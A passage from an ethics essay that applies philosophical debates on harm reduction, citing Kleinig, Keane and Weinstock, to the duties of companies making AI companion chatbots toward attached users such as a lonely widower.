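This objection changes what the company can take credit for, but it doesn't make the safety measures wrong. Users still need them, and the company owes users both those measures and an end to the harm it causes. It should therefore remove a companion's harmful features before adding tools to help users cope with them. The objection also applies to discouragement, because a company that hooks people and then reminds them to take breaks is also responding to harm it caused.

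Withdrawing the product may not be enough to meet the duty, since a sudden closure would also harm the people the company had encouraged to become attached.

### Is harm reduction morally neutral?

Supporters of harm reduction often call it value-neutral, meaning that it takes no side on whether people should use drugs and only reduces the damage. That would suit a companion company well, because it could avoid saying whether it is good for a man to spend his evenings with a chatbot.

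Kleinig considers several meanings of the claim and rejects them all. Harm reduction can't be a mere technique, because its supporters think that less harm is good and because deciding what counts as harm takes a moral judgment. They also don't usually treat the activity itself as neutral. Kleinig notes that most defenders of needle exchange concede that a large rise in drug use would be a problem for it even if total harm fell. Similarly, a companion designer isn't neutral about use if he would be troubled by a safer product that did less harm overall but tripled the hours people spent with it.

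Keane, in *Critiques of harm reduction, morality and the promise of human rights*, defends the claim differently. She argues that professing neutrality is a powerful move in a debate full of moral condemnation, because it lets people provide care without first winning an argument about whether drug users deserve it. Kleinig grants that this is shrewd but thinks it can fail. In the United States, supporters of needle exchange often presented it as a scientific question while opponents presented it as a moral one, and many proposals lost. Fry, Treloar and Maher similarly argue that harm reduction has suffered from the lack of an agreed moral framework.

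Keane's advice suits the companion's conversations, while Kleinig's applies to the company's choice of what to measure. The widower doesn't need a lecture at eleven at night about the value of human friendship. But if the company counts lost sleep and ignores lost friends, it has decided that a contented man with no visitors has no problem. It should state that decision publicly so that people who disagree can challenge it.

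Designers who choose harm reduction should explain why they accept the use of AI companions at all. Weinstock (2020), in *Disagreement, Unenforceability, and Harm Reduction*, distinguishes two reasons for harm reduction: nobody can enforce a ban, and reasonable people disagree about the activity. The first reason is strong for heroin but weaker here, because a company can restrict its own companion overnight, even if some users then go elsewhere. Harm reduction for companions therefore has to rest mostly on disagreement about how much an evening with one is worth. A designer who takes that disagreement seriously would let users and their families help decide which harms to count, and would ask a widower, for example, whether he considers his lack of visitors a harm.
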